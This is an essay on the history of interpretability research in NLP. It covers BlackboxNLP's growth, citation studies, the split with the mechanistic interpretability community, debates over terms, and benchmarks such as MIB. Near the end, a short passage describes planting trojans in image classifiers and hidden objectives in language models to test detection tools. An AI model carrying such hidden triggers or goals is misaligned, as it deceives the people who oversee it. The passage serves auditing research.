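| Edition | Submissions | Full papers | Extended abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels, 2018 | 75 or 76 | 33 | 23 |
| Florence, 2019 | – | 29 | 16 |
| Singapore, 2023 | 66 | 29 | 17 |
| Suzhou, 2025 | 99 | 28 | 26 |

The 2019 figures come from the BlackboxNLP (2019) proceedings, the Singapore figures from the 2023 proceedings, and the Suzhou figures from the BlackboxNLP (2025) proceedings, which also contain three shared-task entries. On the ACL Anthology's *BlackboxNLP* page, the number of items per edition peaked at 44 in 2021 and was back to 33 by 2025. A one-day meeting can fit only so many talks and posters, so more submissions mostly meant more rejections. The organisers accepted about 70% of submissions in 2023 and under 60% in 2025. They scheduled the ninth edition, BlackboxNLP (2026), for 28 October in Budapest.

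Most of the growth was in the conference track. Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period. Classification may explain part of the increase, because they counted every paper in EMNLP 2023's "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" track as interpretability and analysis.

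### How much the rest of NLP uses interpretability research

Critics often say that interpretability research doesn't help anyone build better systems. Mosbach and colleagues tested this with citation data and a survey. They defined interpretability and analysis as any work meant to deepen understanding of NLP systems, so their results cover studies of robustness as well as internals.

They started from 9,248 papers, everything published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, and added the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them. The result was a network of 185,384 papers with 786,376 citations between them. To compare tracks they used the citation success index. For two groups of papers $A$ and $B$ from the same year, it is

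$$\mathrm{CSI}(A,B) = P(\text{citations of } a > \text{citations of } b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are papers drawn at random from the two groups.

Suppose three interpretability papers have 2, 3 and 100 citations, and three translation papers have 1, 4 and 5. The averages are 35 and about 3, but one paper accounts for nearly all of that difference. The interpretability paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs, so the index is 56%, only a little above the 50% that would mean no advantage. For real papers from 2023, the index for interpretability against machine translation was 57.1%. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year. Interpretability papers thus had a modest advantage over papers in most other tracks, and the index shows that a few famous papers were not the cause.

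Mosbach and colleagues also wanted to know who was citing these papers. Most of the 185,384 papers had never gone through an ACL or EMNLP track, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict a track from the title and abstract. Its F1 score was 0.61 out of a possible 1. F1 combines precision (the share of papers given a label that belong under it) with recall (the share of papers belonging under a label that are given it). The researchers then checked the classifier against 556 papers they had labelled by hand. It was right about every paper it labelled as interpretability, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers.

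By these labels, most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track. Mosbach and colleagues think the classifier's errors make their positive results conservative. But the errors could inflate this result, because when the classifier misses an interpretability paper, that paper's citations to its own field are counted as coming from outside. The researchers therefore repeated the count using only papers whose track they knew. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, 846 (37%) came from other interpretability papers. Most citations still came from outside the track, though interpretability papers cited one another far more often than would be expected from their share of the papers with known tracks, which was about 7%. Use also varied a lot by subject, with interpretability papers making up 11.2% of the references in the large language models track and 1.3% of those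 in sentiment analysis.

Another of their measures, betweenness centrality, picks out papers that connect parts of a network. Imagine a paper on translation and a paper on social bias that don't cite each other, but both cite the same paper on probing. The shortest path between them runs through the probing paper. The centrality of a paper $v$ is the share of all such shortest paths that pass through it, averaged over every pair of other papers $s$ and $t$:

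$$B(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between $s$ and $t$, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that go through $v$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The values are tiny because the network is large. The median interpretability paper scored $1.23 \times 10^{-7}$, second only to the median paper on large language models, at $1.95 \times 10^{-7}$.

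In a network built outward from two NLP conferences, this measure mainly shows that interpretability connects different topics within NLP. Some researchers use it as a sign of interdisciplinary work, but here it gives little information about whether linguists or psychologists read the papers.

A citation is also weak evidence that anyone used a result, since authors often cite papers just for background, which was the most common reason for citing the influential interpretability papers. Mosbach and colleagues therefore looked at 456 papers from outside the track that Semantic Scholar, the search engine that supplied their data, classed as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third of the 456 proposed a new method, such as a way to reduce social bias in a model. This is decent evidence against the critics. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers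 from outside interpretability showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper, so the best-known models and datasets apparently owed little to this research.

### What the survey respondents wanted

In the spring of 2024, 138 people answered the survey, and 61% of them did not work on interpretability. All but five considered the research important, most often because it helps people understand what models can and can't do. Among those who didn't work on interpretability, 60% got research ideas from it, and 65% had changed their minds about models' abilities because of it. Most respondents agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability research, but not that progress would have been impossible. They considered it most useful for work on bias and reasoning, and 31% considered it unimportant for engineering large models.

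People who care about a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it, so 133 out of 138 is weak evidence about NLP researchers in general. The researchers running the survey recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and their own networks. Doctoral students made up 41% of respondents, and only five respondents were full professors. One respondent objected that the questions covered whether the research was useful but not whether it was the best use of limited time, which is probably what its critics doubt. Others, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," rejected the premise that it had to be useful to NLP.

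Respondents who worked on interpretability, or who read a lot of it, gave it less credit for progress in NLP than the others did. They may be better informed. They may also be judging a different set of papers, as Mosbach and colleagues point out, since outsiders mostly come across the famous ones.

Respondents found four things missing. A quarter of those who answered this question wanted a unified picture instead of isolated findings about single models. Others wanted results that engineers could act on. Some wanted more work with human users and with experts from other disciplines, even though BlackboxNLP's founders had set out to bring disciplines together. In 10% of the answers, respondents complained that researchers still didn't agree on which methods to trust. Alishahi and colleagues had raised the same problem six years earlier, and the field had grown considerably since then without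 solving it.

### Joint work, or just the same room?

The historian of physics Peter Galison studied how theorists, experimenters and engineers cooperate when they understand the same equipment or equation differently. In *Image and Logic* (1997), he compared them to peoples who trade without sharing a language. Traders develop a pidgin, a reduced language good enough for exchanging goods, and they needn't agree on what the goods are for. Galison called such a setting a trading zone. A pidgin sometimes develops into a creole, a full language that the next generation learns from birth. Groups can share a boundary object such as the agreement sentences while hardly talking to each other, but in a trading zone they have to develop some common language.

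Researchers at BlackboxNLP had a shared vocabulary to some extent. "Surprisal" and "minimal pair" came from psychology and linguistics, and engineers at the workshop soon used them without comment. Researchers also borrowed methods from other fields. Giulianelli and colleagues applied a technique from brain research to their probes, and in 2019 Samira Abnar and three co-authors presented a comparison of language models and brains that used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience.

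The field also borrowed from formal language theory, which classifies artificial languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. In an invited talk in 2018, Yoav Goldberg discussed a comparison of the LSTM with the GRU, a similar design that engineers had treated as largely interchangeable with it. The values in a GRU's memory have to stay between −1 and 1, while those in an LSTM's memory can keep growing. An LSTM can therefore count by adding to a value at each step, which it needs to do to recognise strings made of some number of *a*'s followed by exactly as many *b*'s. The GRU is much worse at this. Engineers learned of this practical difference from a question that linguists and theorists had asked about grammars.

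Several teams at the first workshop also included researchers from different disciplines. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths worked on a study that tested a question-answering network on tasks modelled on experiments with children. The linguist Brian Dillon and the computer scientist Brendan O'Connor, with two colleagues, ran the English side of a translation dataset through a grammar hand-written by linguists to see how many of its sentences were grammatical. The linguist Robert Frank and the computer scientist Dana Angluin were on a team that gave networks an external memory suited to nested structure. LSTM networks, which could work without this memory, made little use of it. Frank and several of the same co-authors returned the following year with a related paper.

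In all three teams, though, the senior researchers from the two fields worked at the same university (Berkeley, Massachusetts Amherst and Yale, respectively), so they didn't need a workshop to meet. BlackboxNLP gave them an audience that would appreciate both halves of the work, which may have encouraged others to try the same. But these teams are not evidence that the venue created new partnerships.

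The hoped-for increase in neuroscientists mostly did not happen. The 2019 workshop had an invited talk by Michael Bonner, who studies human vision. In 2023 and 2025, no title in the programme referred to the brain, and all four invited speakers came from NLP or machine learning. Titles are a crude measure, but the contrast with the first two years is clear. The share of papers on linguistics may have fallen too. Eight of the 29 full papers in 2023 had titles about a specific feature of grammar or meaning, such as negation or determiners, compared with three of 28 in 2025.

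Neuroscientists remained interested in language models. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) gives the alignment of model representations with brain activity as an example of what scientists do with a model's internals. Calderon and Reichart also used a language model to sort about 2,000 interpretability papers from inside and outside NLP, and its labels agreed with those of human experts more than 90% of the time. But most researchers outside NLP rarely tried to explain a model's internal components. They preferred ready-made tools developed outside NLP, such as SHAP and LIME, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Such scores are more useful than a circuit diagram to a doctor who wants to know why a system flagged a particular patient.

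Within NLP, the pidgin seems to have become something like a creole. Verna Dankers co-authored a paper at the 2019 workshop, reviewed for the workshop in 2023 and gave one of its invited talks in 2025. Researchers like her don't have to translate between linguistics and engineering, since they learned both together. They may also have less reason to seek out linguists. A 2023 citation study by Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues, cited by Mosbach and colleagues, found that NLP as a whole had become more insular.

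The workshop had some contact with safety-motivated researchers, although much of their work appeared on blogs and forums rather than at conferences. Catherine Olsson of Anthropic, the lead author of a well-known paper on induction heads, gave an invited talk in 2022. A year later Neel Nanda, another researcher from that community, was an author of a paper chosen for a talk. The 2025 programme included *Circuit-Tracer*, a software library for finding circuits, by Michael Hanna, Mateusz Piotrowski and two Anthropic researchers, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen. Hanna was a regular at BlackboxNLP who had co-written a paper for the 2023 workshop and reviewed for it in both years. But he and Piotrowski developed the library as Anthropic fellows, and the fellowship let them work for months alongside the people who had invented the method, which a one-day workshop could not offer.

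## The word "mechanistic" and the two communities that used it

Anthropic's researchers describe the work behind *Circuit-Tracer* as mechanistic interpretability. Many people at BlackboxNLP had studied the internals of language models for years without using that phrase, and some of them couldn't see what it added. In 2024 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote on Twitter that the main difference between mechanistic interpretability and other interpretability work seemed to be the authors' social network.

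Saphra and Wiegreffe largely agree, and they trace the history of the word through two communities. Members of the NLP interpretability community came to the subject through ACL conferences, while members of the mechanistic interpretability community came to it through AI safety or the work of Chris Olah, who coined the phrase. From 2021 both groups studied language models, often with the same methods, but they rarely read each other's work.

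### Four meanings

In its narrow technical meaning, "mechanistic interpretability" is research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network. A causal mechanism is a function that turns causes into effects in a regular way, so researchers have to show that changing something inside the model changes its output. The broad technical meaning includes any description of a model's weights or activations, even without this causal evidence. The narrow cultural meaning covers any research from the mechanistic community, whatever its methods. The broad cultural meaning includes all interpretability research, especially on language models.

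Here is how four pieces of research fare under each meaning:

| Research | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study of induction heads (2022) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The agreement test of Linzen and colleagues (2016) | no | no | no | yes |
| Zhang and Bowman's probes for parts of speech (2018) | no | yes | no | yes |
| ROME (2022) | yes | yes | no | yes |

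The agreement test is not mechanistic under either technical meaning because it uses only the model's outputs. Zhang and Bowman looked inside their networks but did not intervene on them. Either study would count as mechanistic under the narrow cultural meaning if a member of the mechanistic community had run it.

Under the strictest definition, used by some researchers including Atticus Geiger and Aaron Mueller, a "mechanistic" explanation must give a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that this excludes even induction heads, because the step that detects the repeating pattern is missing. Neel Nanda disagrees, and lists induction heads as an example of an end-to-end circuit in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a popular guide for newcomers. Nanda seems to be satisfied with a path that runs from the words through two attention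 heads to the prediction, while Saphra and Wiegreffe also want to know what activates that path.

ROME is a method for editing facts in a language model. Kevin Meng and three co-authors used activation patching to find where the model stored those facts. Nanda's guide credits the technique to the ROME paper. Yet, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the guide classified activation patching, but not the ROME paper, as mechanistic interpretability.

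One could defend this by saying that Meng and colleagues located facts without working out an algorithm, since Nanda defines the field as reverse engineering a network's weights into algorithms that people can understand. But activation patching doesn't produce an algorithm by itself either. The guide's discussion of the boundary with other interpretability research relied mostly on the field's "culture" and "research taste".

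### From saliency maps to circuits

The word had a clearer purpose when Olah chose it, which was to persuade researchers who distrusted interpretability to take a second look. Around 2018, most machine learning researchers who worked on interpretability studied image classifiers. Their main tool was the saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Many of their colleagues distrusted these maps. Olah later recalled a senior colleague at Google Brain remarking that "all interpretability is bullshit" because saliency maps had been so disappointing.

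The word first appeared in public in March 2020, in a note on author contributions in *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI. *Zoom In* proposed studying a network's neurons and connections one by one, as a biologist studies cells. The team spent thousands of hours doing this with an image classifier called InceptionV1. One example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle.

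They gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Some used methods from neuroscience, such as rotating an image and checking that one neuron stops firing as the next in its family starts. They could also read a curve-detecting algorithm off the weights. When they set weights by hand to follow that algorithm, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Such claims are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

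Few people in computer vision worked like this at the time. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability had no shared paradigm, in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense, because researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. They took much of their advice from neuroscientists, whom they thanked at length.

Several of them then moved to Anthropic and, in 2021, began studying language models. They compared this work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. In computer vision they had offered an alternative to the usual approach, but for about five years NLP researchers had already been probing language models, studying their attention heads and looking for meaningful neurons. The new work's account of induction heads explained how two heads work together, whereas earlier studies had mostly described attention heads one at a time.

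The newcomers had little reason to know about the older research. Machine learning researchers still treated language as one application among many. Saphra found that in 2020, papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, were more than three times as likely to cite the main computer vision conference as to cite any ACL conference.

### Forums, Slack and the preprint rule

Until mid-2023, members of the mechanistic community shared most of their results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Slack and Discord groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Many had never worked in machine learning and joined because they believed that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding models could reduce the danger. From 2021, many entered through the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers.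 Someone trained this way could do good work without hearing of BlackboxNLP.

Some safety researchers also had a principled reason not to publish. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed in 2023 whether interpretability results might help developers build more powerful models, which would be a drawback if those models are dangerous. Others in the same community wanted more contact with academics.

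The ACL also made contact harder. To keep reviewing anonymous, it barred authors from posting preprints between one month before the submission deadline and the decision, which could take months. This put off people used to posting results the same week. Michael Saxon, an NLP researcher, complained that the rule put young ACL authors at a disadvantage because competitors at other conferences could publicise their work at once. The ACL dropped the rule in 2024.

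Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have assumed NLP researchers stayed off their forums because they weren't interested, when many didn't know the forums existed. A conventional literature search would not have helped, because much of the work had appeared on blogs and forums. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) surveyed the field through research databases for *Unboxing the Black Box* and found that the databases leave out these sources.

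### The complaints of 2023

The two communities began paying closer attention to each other when mechanistic researchers started submitting papers to academic conferences. NLP researchers complained on Twitter that the new papers ignored theirs. Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, one of the organisers of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's internal representations, but said it had not engaged with about five years of research on the subject. Shauli Ravfogel, who had run the experiments on Basque, said that many of the claims in one post had already been published.

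Belinkov also invited the newcomers to submit their work to NLP conferences, even if they disagreed with other approaches. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability that December. At the panel, Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers were trying to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at the NLP venues devoted to interpretability.

They mostly created new venues. In 2024 ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, and researchers around Boston founded another, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI). Both were open to the older community. Mor Geva and Geiger, who both had roots in NLP, helped Nanda and four others organise the ICML workshop, and established NLP researchers spoke at both events. Still, anyone following the whole subject now had more meetings to attend.

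Meanwhile, NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who belong to the NLP community, give mostly practical reasons. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, had given millions of dollars in grants for it. The technical boundary had also weakened by then. Mechanistic researchers had adopted methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes. Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which rely on the same idea.

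### Did the split waste effort?

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the division led to duplicated research and kept useful knowledge from spreading. They are right only if the two communities asked the same questions and one rediscovered what it could have learned with less effort by reading the other's work.

Probing fits the argument best. Both communities used probes, although the newcomers were more likely to look for truth and falsehood than for parts of speech. By 2019 NLP researchers knew that probes need a baseline and that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Mechanistic researchers later ran into the same problem with their own probes and with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 Mueller and colleagues argued that researchers should test autoencoder features by intervening on them. Giulianelli and colleagues had done this kind of test with a probe six years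 earlier. Belinkov's complaint was about method as well as credit, because Zou and colleagues had overlooked improved baselines, and a weak baseline makes a new method look better than it is. Some effort was surely wasted, but nobody has measured how much.

Activation patching is a weaker example. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, by Jesse Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues. To study gender bias, Vig and colleagues gave a model a phrase such as "The nurse said that", changed "nurse" to "man", and measured how much of the resulting shift between "she" and "he" passed through a particular neuron or attention head. They measured this by keeping the original phrase but giving that one component the value it would have had with "man".

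Nanda's guide was therefore wrong to say that the ROME paper introduced the technique. Meng and colleagues cited Vig and colleagues, and Belinkov co-wrote both papers, so nobody had to reinvent it. Mechanistic researchers learned the technique from the NLP community without realizing it. The error probably hurt later readers more than it hurt Nanda, since anyone who traced activation patching back only to 2022 could miss two years of earlier results. A shared venue wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because the paper by Vig and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, one of the general machine learning conferences that the mechanistic community prefers.

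Sparse coding has an even more tangled history. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues used a kind of sparse autoencoder to turn word vectors into mostly-zero vectors that were easier to interpret, and other NLP researchers published related work over the next few years. Anthropic's well-known 2023 study of sparse autoencoders broke down a language model's activations, which change with context, whereas the 2018 work used one fixed vector per word. By mid-2024 researchers could break down the activations of models with billions of parameters.

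The mechanistic community probably didn't need to get the idea from NLP. Sparse autoencoders build on 1990s research on natural images, for which Barez and colleagues cite Bruno Olshausen and David Field, and the community could draw on that research itself. Olshausen was among the neuroscientists Olah and colleagues thanked in 2020. Two communities that borrow from the same source can produce similar work without repeating each other.

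The two communities asked many of the same questions, but of these three methods, only probing gives clear evidence of rediscovery. The newcomers' work also had several merits.

Independent rediscovery can confirm a result. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps hardly changed when they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones. Zhang and Bowman found much the same problem with probes that year. The two results give a good reason to try any interpretability method on an untrained network, whatever the model or the data. But agreement confirms a result only if somebody notices it and the two groups haven't made the same mistake. If two teams both probe without a control, their agreement may only reflect what the probes memorised.

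The newcomers also brought people and money. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on which Nanda was interviewed in 2025, described the field as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell, asked people who had not yet started a doctorate which research area excited them most, they overwhelmingly chose mechanistic interpretability. Some NLP researchers also took up the search for circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept all this and credit the mechanistic community with the subject's popularity. But this growth doesn't answer their argument, because the newcomers could have brought the same people, money and ideas and also read the older papers. A better reply would be that the mechanistic community grew quickly *because* it was separate. People without a background in machine learning could contribute to a forum long before they could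 have published at an ACL conference. This is plausible, but I know of no evidence that tests it.

Some people on the safety forums did read academic research. In 2021 a post on the Alignment Forum summarised 70 recent interpretability papers and linked to 90 more, and readers received it warmly. Its two authors were at universities, so the post shows that academic work was available on the forum, not that self-taught newcomers were seeking it out. The post also complained that papers from computer vision, NLP and general machine learning conferences formed three clusters that mostly didn't cite one another, even when their methods were extremely similar. Academics were already failing to read each other's work before the mechanistic community turned to language models.

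### Is attention an explanation?

NLP researchers also argued over a word, and their argument went better. An attention head assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each word position it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a model reads "The film was slow but wonderful" and rates the review as positive, and one of its heads puts a weight of 0.7 on "wonderful". That weight alone doesn't show that the model gave this rating because of that word.

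*Attention is not Explanation*, a 2019 paper by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, showed that this can be a mistake. They could often choose very different attention weights, with most of the weight on "film", say, and get almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that even if other weights can lead to the same prediction, this doesn't show that the model's actual weights played no part. They also argued that the dispute depended on what people meant by an explanation, particularly whether an explanation must be faithful by definition.

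An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Bernease Herman drew this distinction in 2017. The attention debate made it important, and Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg discussed it more fully in 2020. The distinction makes the original question easier to answer, since the weight on "wonderful" is clearly a plausible explanation and researchers can run experiments to test whether it is faithful. Safety researchers soon adopted the distinction too. The 2021 forum post used both terms and included a warning that comparing a model's explanations with human ones tests only whether the model's are plausible.

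Both sides published at ACL conferences, where the same people read and reviewed their papers, and in 2023 Jain and Wiegreffe gave a talk about the debate together. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that researchers usually settle arguments about terms in shared venues like these, but that this never happened with "mechanistic". The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jain and Wallace made a claim that others could test with new experiments, while no experiment could settle who belongs to a community.

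The mechanistic community has had the more useful kind of dispute over the word "feature", which has several established meanings. In older NLP systems, a feature was a property an engineer chose, such as whether a word ends in "-ed". Olah and colleagues defined it as a number computed from the input, usually corresponding to a direction in the network's activations. Nanda's guide describes a feature as a property of the input itself, such as being Python code, and calls the idea fuzzy. People who work with sparse autoencoders often use "feature" for an item in the learned dictionary, whether or not it stands for anything a person would recognise. A claim that a model "has 10,000 features" could therefore be about the text, the model or the settings of the autoencoder.

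The dispute over "illusion" concerns a variant of activation patching in which researchers replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Take an invented example, in which two numbers in a model's activations are $(-1, 0)$ after a singular noun and $(1, 0)$ after a plural one. Later layers ignore the first number and use only the second, which is 0 in both cases. The model therefore doesn't use either number to tell singular from plural. Now suppose a researcher patches the singular run along the diagonal direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The component along $u$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in the singular run and $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the plural run, so the patch gives

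$$(-1, 0) + \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\,u = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0, 1).$$

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, and the output may change with it. The patch has only activated a path that the model doesn't normally use for this, but the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model stores number there.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, including Nanda, called such results an interpretability illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied that these effects naturally result from how models arrange information, and that researchers can learn something about that arrangement from them. The calculation is not in doubt. The patch supports the claim that changing this direction can control the model, but not the claim that the model normally relies on it. In this exchange, members of the two communities were at least reading and answering each other.

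### How far the communities have merged

By late 2026 many of the same people were writing together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as academics such as Geva, Geiger and David Bau. Saphra co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which starts its history of the field with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969, continues through Elman's networks and the probing studies of 2016 to 2019, and treats much of this work as part of mechanistic interpretability's past. Newcomers who learn from this survey will get a very different picture from those whose tutorials started the history in 2021. In the same period, researchers from both communities built a joint benchmark for their methods.

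Barez and colleagues say that scattered communities "increasingly converged" under the term. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash led to productive dialogue, and observe that researchers now often classify probing as a mechanistic method. Neither survey measures the change, and people who agree to write a joint survey are probably among those most eager to cooperate. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also describe AI safety as the goal that united the two communities, which doesn't fit the many linguists who wanted to learn about grammar.

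Nanda's change of view is more direct evidence that methods have converged. Nanda's guide had treated reverse engineering a model's weights as the gold standard, but in 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, "I have become a big convert to probes," calling them a simple and boring technique that works.

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the mechanistic community still has no agreed formal account of what counts as a mechanistic description, and its research remains largely qualitative. The word "alignment" is similarly ambiguous. The term "mechanistic interpretability" is also less common in journals than its popularity among students suggests. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science and found 23 publications from 2024 on mechanistic interpretability in machine learning, compared with 960 on interpretable machine learning. Their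 search would have missed forum posts and any paper on the same subject that didn't use the phrase.

Citations give a less encouraging picture, although the available figures cover whole fields and not interpretability alone. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, collected 32,559 papers from major conferences in NLP, computer vision and machine learning, with NeurIPS alone representing machine learning. For each pair of fields they calculated

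$$\text{propensity} = \frac{\text{observed citations}}{\text{citations expected if authors chose papers at random}}.$$

From 2022 to 2024, NeurIPS papers cited NLP papers at 0.38 times the expected rate. NLP papers made up 41% of the collection, so they received about 16% of the citations that NeurIPS papers made within it. Vision papers cited NLP papers at only 0.11 times the expected rate.

NLP papers directed about 82% of their citations within the collection to other NLP papers, while NeurIPS papers directed about 65% to other NeurIPS papers. These shares come from multiplying how often each group cited itself, relative to the expected rate, by the group's share of the collection. The relative rate alone was slightly lower for NLP (1.99) than for NeurIPS (2.26), but it makes NLP look more open than it was because NLP papers made up more of the collection. Some of this self-citation is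 reasonable, since a NeurIPS paper on robot control has no need to cite work on grammar.

NLP has also long been turning inward. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and Abdalla, 2023) analysed about 77,000 NLP papers and 3.1 million of their citations. Its score for how widely the citations were spread across 23 fields fell from 0.58 in 1980 to a record low of 0.31 in 2022. Less than 8% of the citations went to linguistics, and less than 3% to mathematics and psychology.

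These figures mostly predate the joint surveys, so they can't show whether interpretability researchers have since started citing each other more. They do suggest that the choice of venue still matters. A mechanistic researcher who moves from forum posts to NeurIPS papers joins a part of academia where authors cite relatively little NLP research.

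## Benchmarks that compare interpretability methods

Researchers can't tell from joint papers and shared terms which method to trust, and until recently most people who invented a method also chose the tests for it. BlackboxNLP's founders had wanted shared tasks since 2018, and in 2025 the workshop ran a shared task on interpretability methods, using a benchmark that people from both communities had built.

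### The common task method

Shared tasks became standard in speech recognition and machine translation after funders lost confidence in both fields. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation and judged that researchers were charmed by theories but could not produce good translations. Funding for translation almost disappeared. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, also stopped funding speech research in the mid-1970s, and when it resumed around 1986, it ran the research as a contest.

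In what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method, competing teams get the same training data and accept the same measure in advance, such as the share of words a system gets wrong. A referee runs each system on a test set that no team can see and reports the scores. A funder can then tell whether systems are improving without trusting anybody's theory. Liberman observed that error rates under this method tend to fall by a steady percentage each year until they near a limit, mostly through many small improvements.

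*Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) attributes machine learning's speed more to three practices than to any one invention: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun at once, and competing on tasks with an agreed score. A field that lacks any of the three gets stuck. The 2009 Netflix contest had data and a score, but competitors generally did not share their code, so others could not build on it. Clinical researchers often can't share their patients' data. Before 2025, much interpretability research had shared data and code but no common score for researchers to try to beat.

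Donoho, a statistician, supports this mainly with examples. Fields with successful contests also tend to have goals that are easy to measure, which may explain part of their success. Donoho also warns that a contest alone achieves little. When scores are close, a set of random tweaks can win by luck, and other researchers have to read the winning code to notice. Still, the idea has spread to cognitive science, one of the disciplines that interpretability grew out of. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) recommends all three habits to the field, and cites a large check of published work in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses reproduced.

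### The missing answer key

A speech recognition contest is easy to score because people can write down what the speaker said. Most language model benchmarks also rely on answers from people, such as the linguists who supplied them for BLiMP.

A benchmark for interpretability methods has to score explanations of models, which is much harder than scoring the models' answers. Suppose two methods each produce a circuit for how GPT-2 chooses between "is" and "are", and the two circuits share only half their components. Nobody knows what GPT-2 actually computes, so the benchmark has no correct answer to score the circuits against.

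Several groups had looked for a way around this before 2025. In the 2015 round of SemEval, a long-running series of NLP competitions, entrants had to rate how similar two pieces of text were, match up their parts and label how the parts were related. The organisers could score the labels, but *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) points out that entrants produced them because the rules required it, and that the labels would have needed more work to explain anything to a user.

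*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) compared systems' explanations with people's. Six systems took part, rating machine translations and pointing to the words responsible for a low rating. One test translation had Serbian troops pursuing "Austria on 20 August in withdrawal" instead of the retreating Austrians. Most of the annotators highlighted "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal", and a system scored well if it highlighted the same words. Fomicheva and colleagues said they tested plausibility, not faithfulness, so a system could give a low rating because the sentence was long and still get a perfect score for highlighting the right words.

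*QUACKIE* (2020) avoided human judgement by building its tasks from question-answering data, where the task itself determines which part of a text matters. This makes scoring objective, but a model may use a shortcut and ignore that part.

Another solution is to plant a flaw in a network, so that the correct explanation is known in advance. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested tools on image classifiers with trojans, which are hidden flaws that make a network misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears in the image. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, made this a contest to help ordinary people recognise the triggers. One of the four entries they describe set a new record, but people still could not identify trojans reliably. Safety researchers have since planted hidden objectives in language models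 for the same purpose. Networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, so a tool that finds a trojan may still miss a flaw that arose naturally.

### How MIB scores a circuit

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests a circuit by intervening on the model. If the circuit carries out a behaviour, the model should keep that behaviour even when everything outside the circuit gets its activations from a different input.

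The main tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering an easy and a hard set of school science questions. Researchers had already studied the first two tasks heavily. Mueller and colleagues added the other two, which hardly anyone had studied, so that methods could not succeed just by suiting familiar tasks. The models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Competitors can practise on a public test set, but the leaderboard uses a private one.

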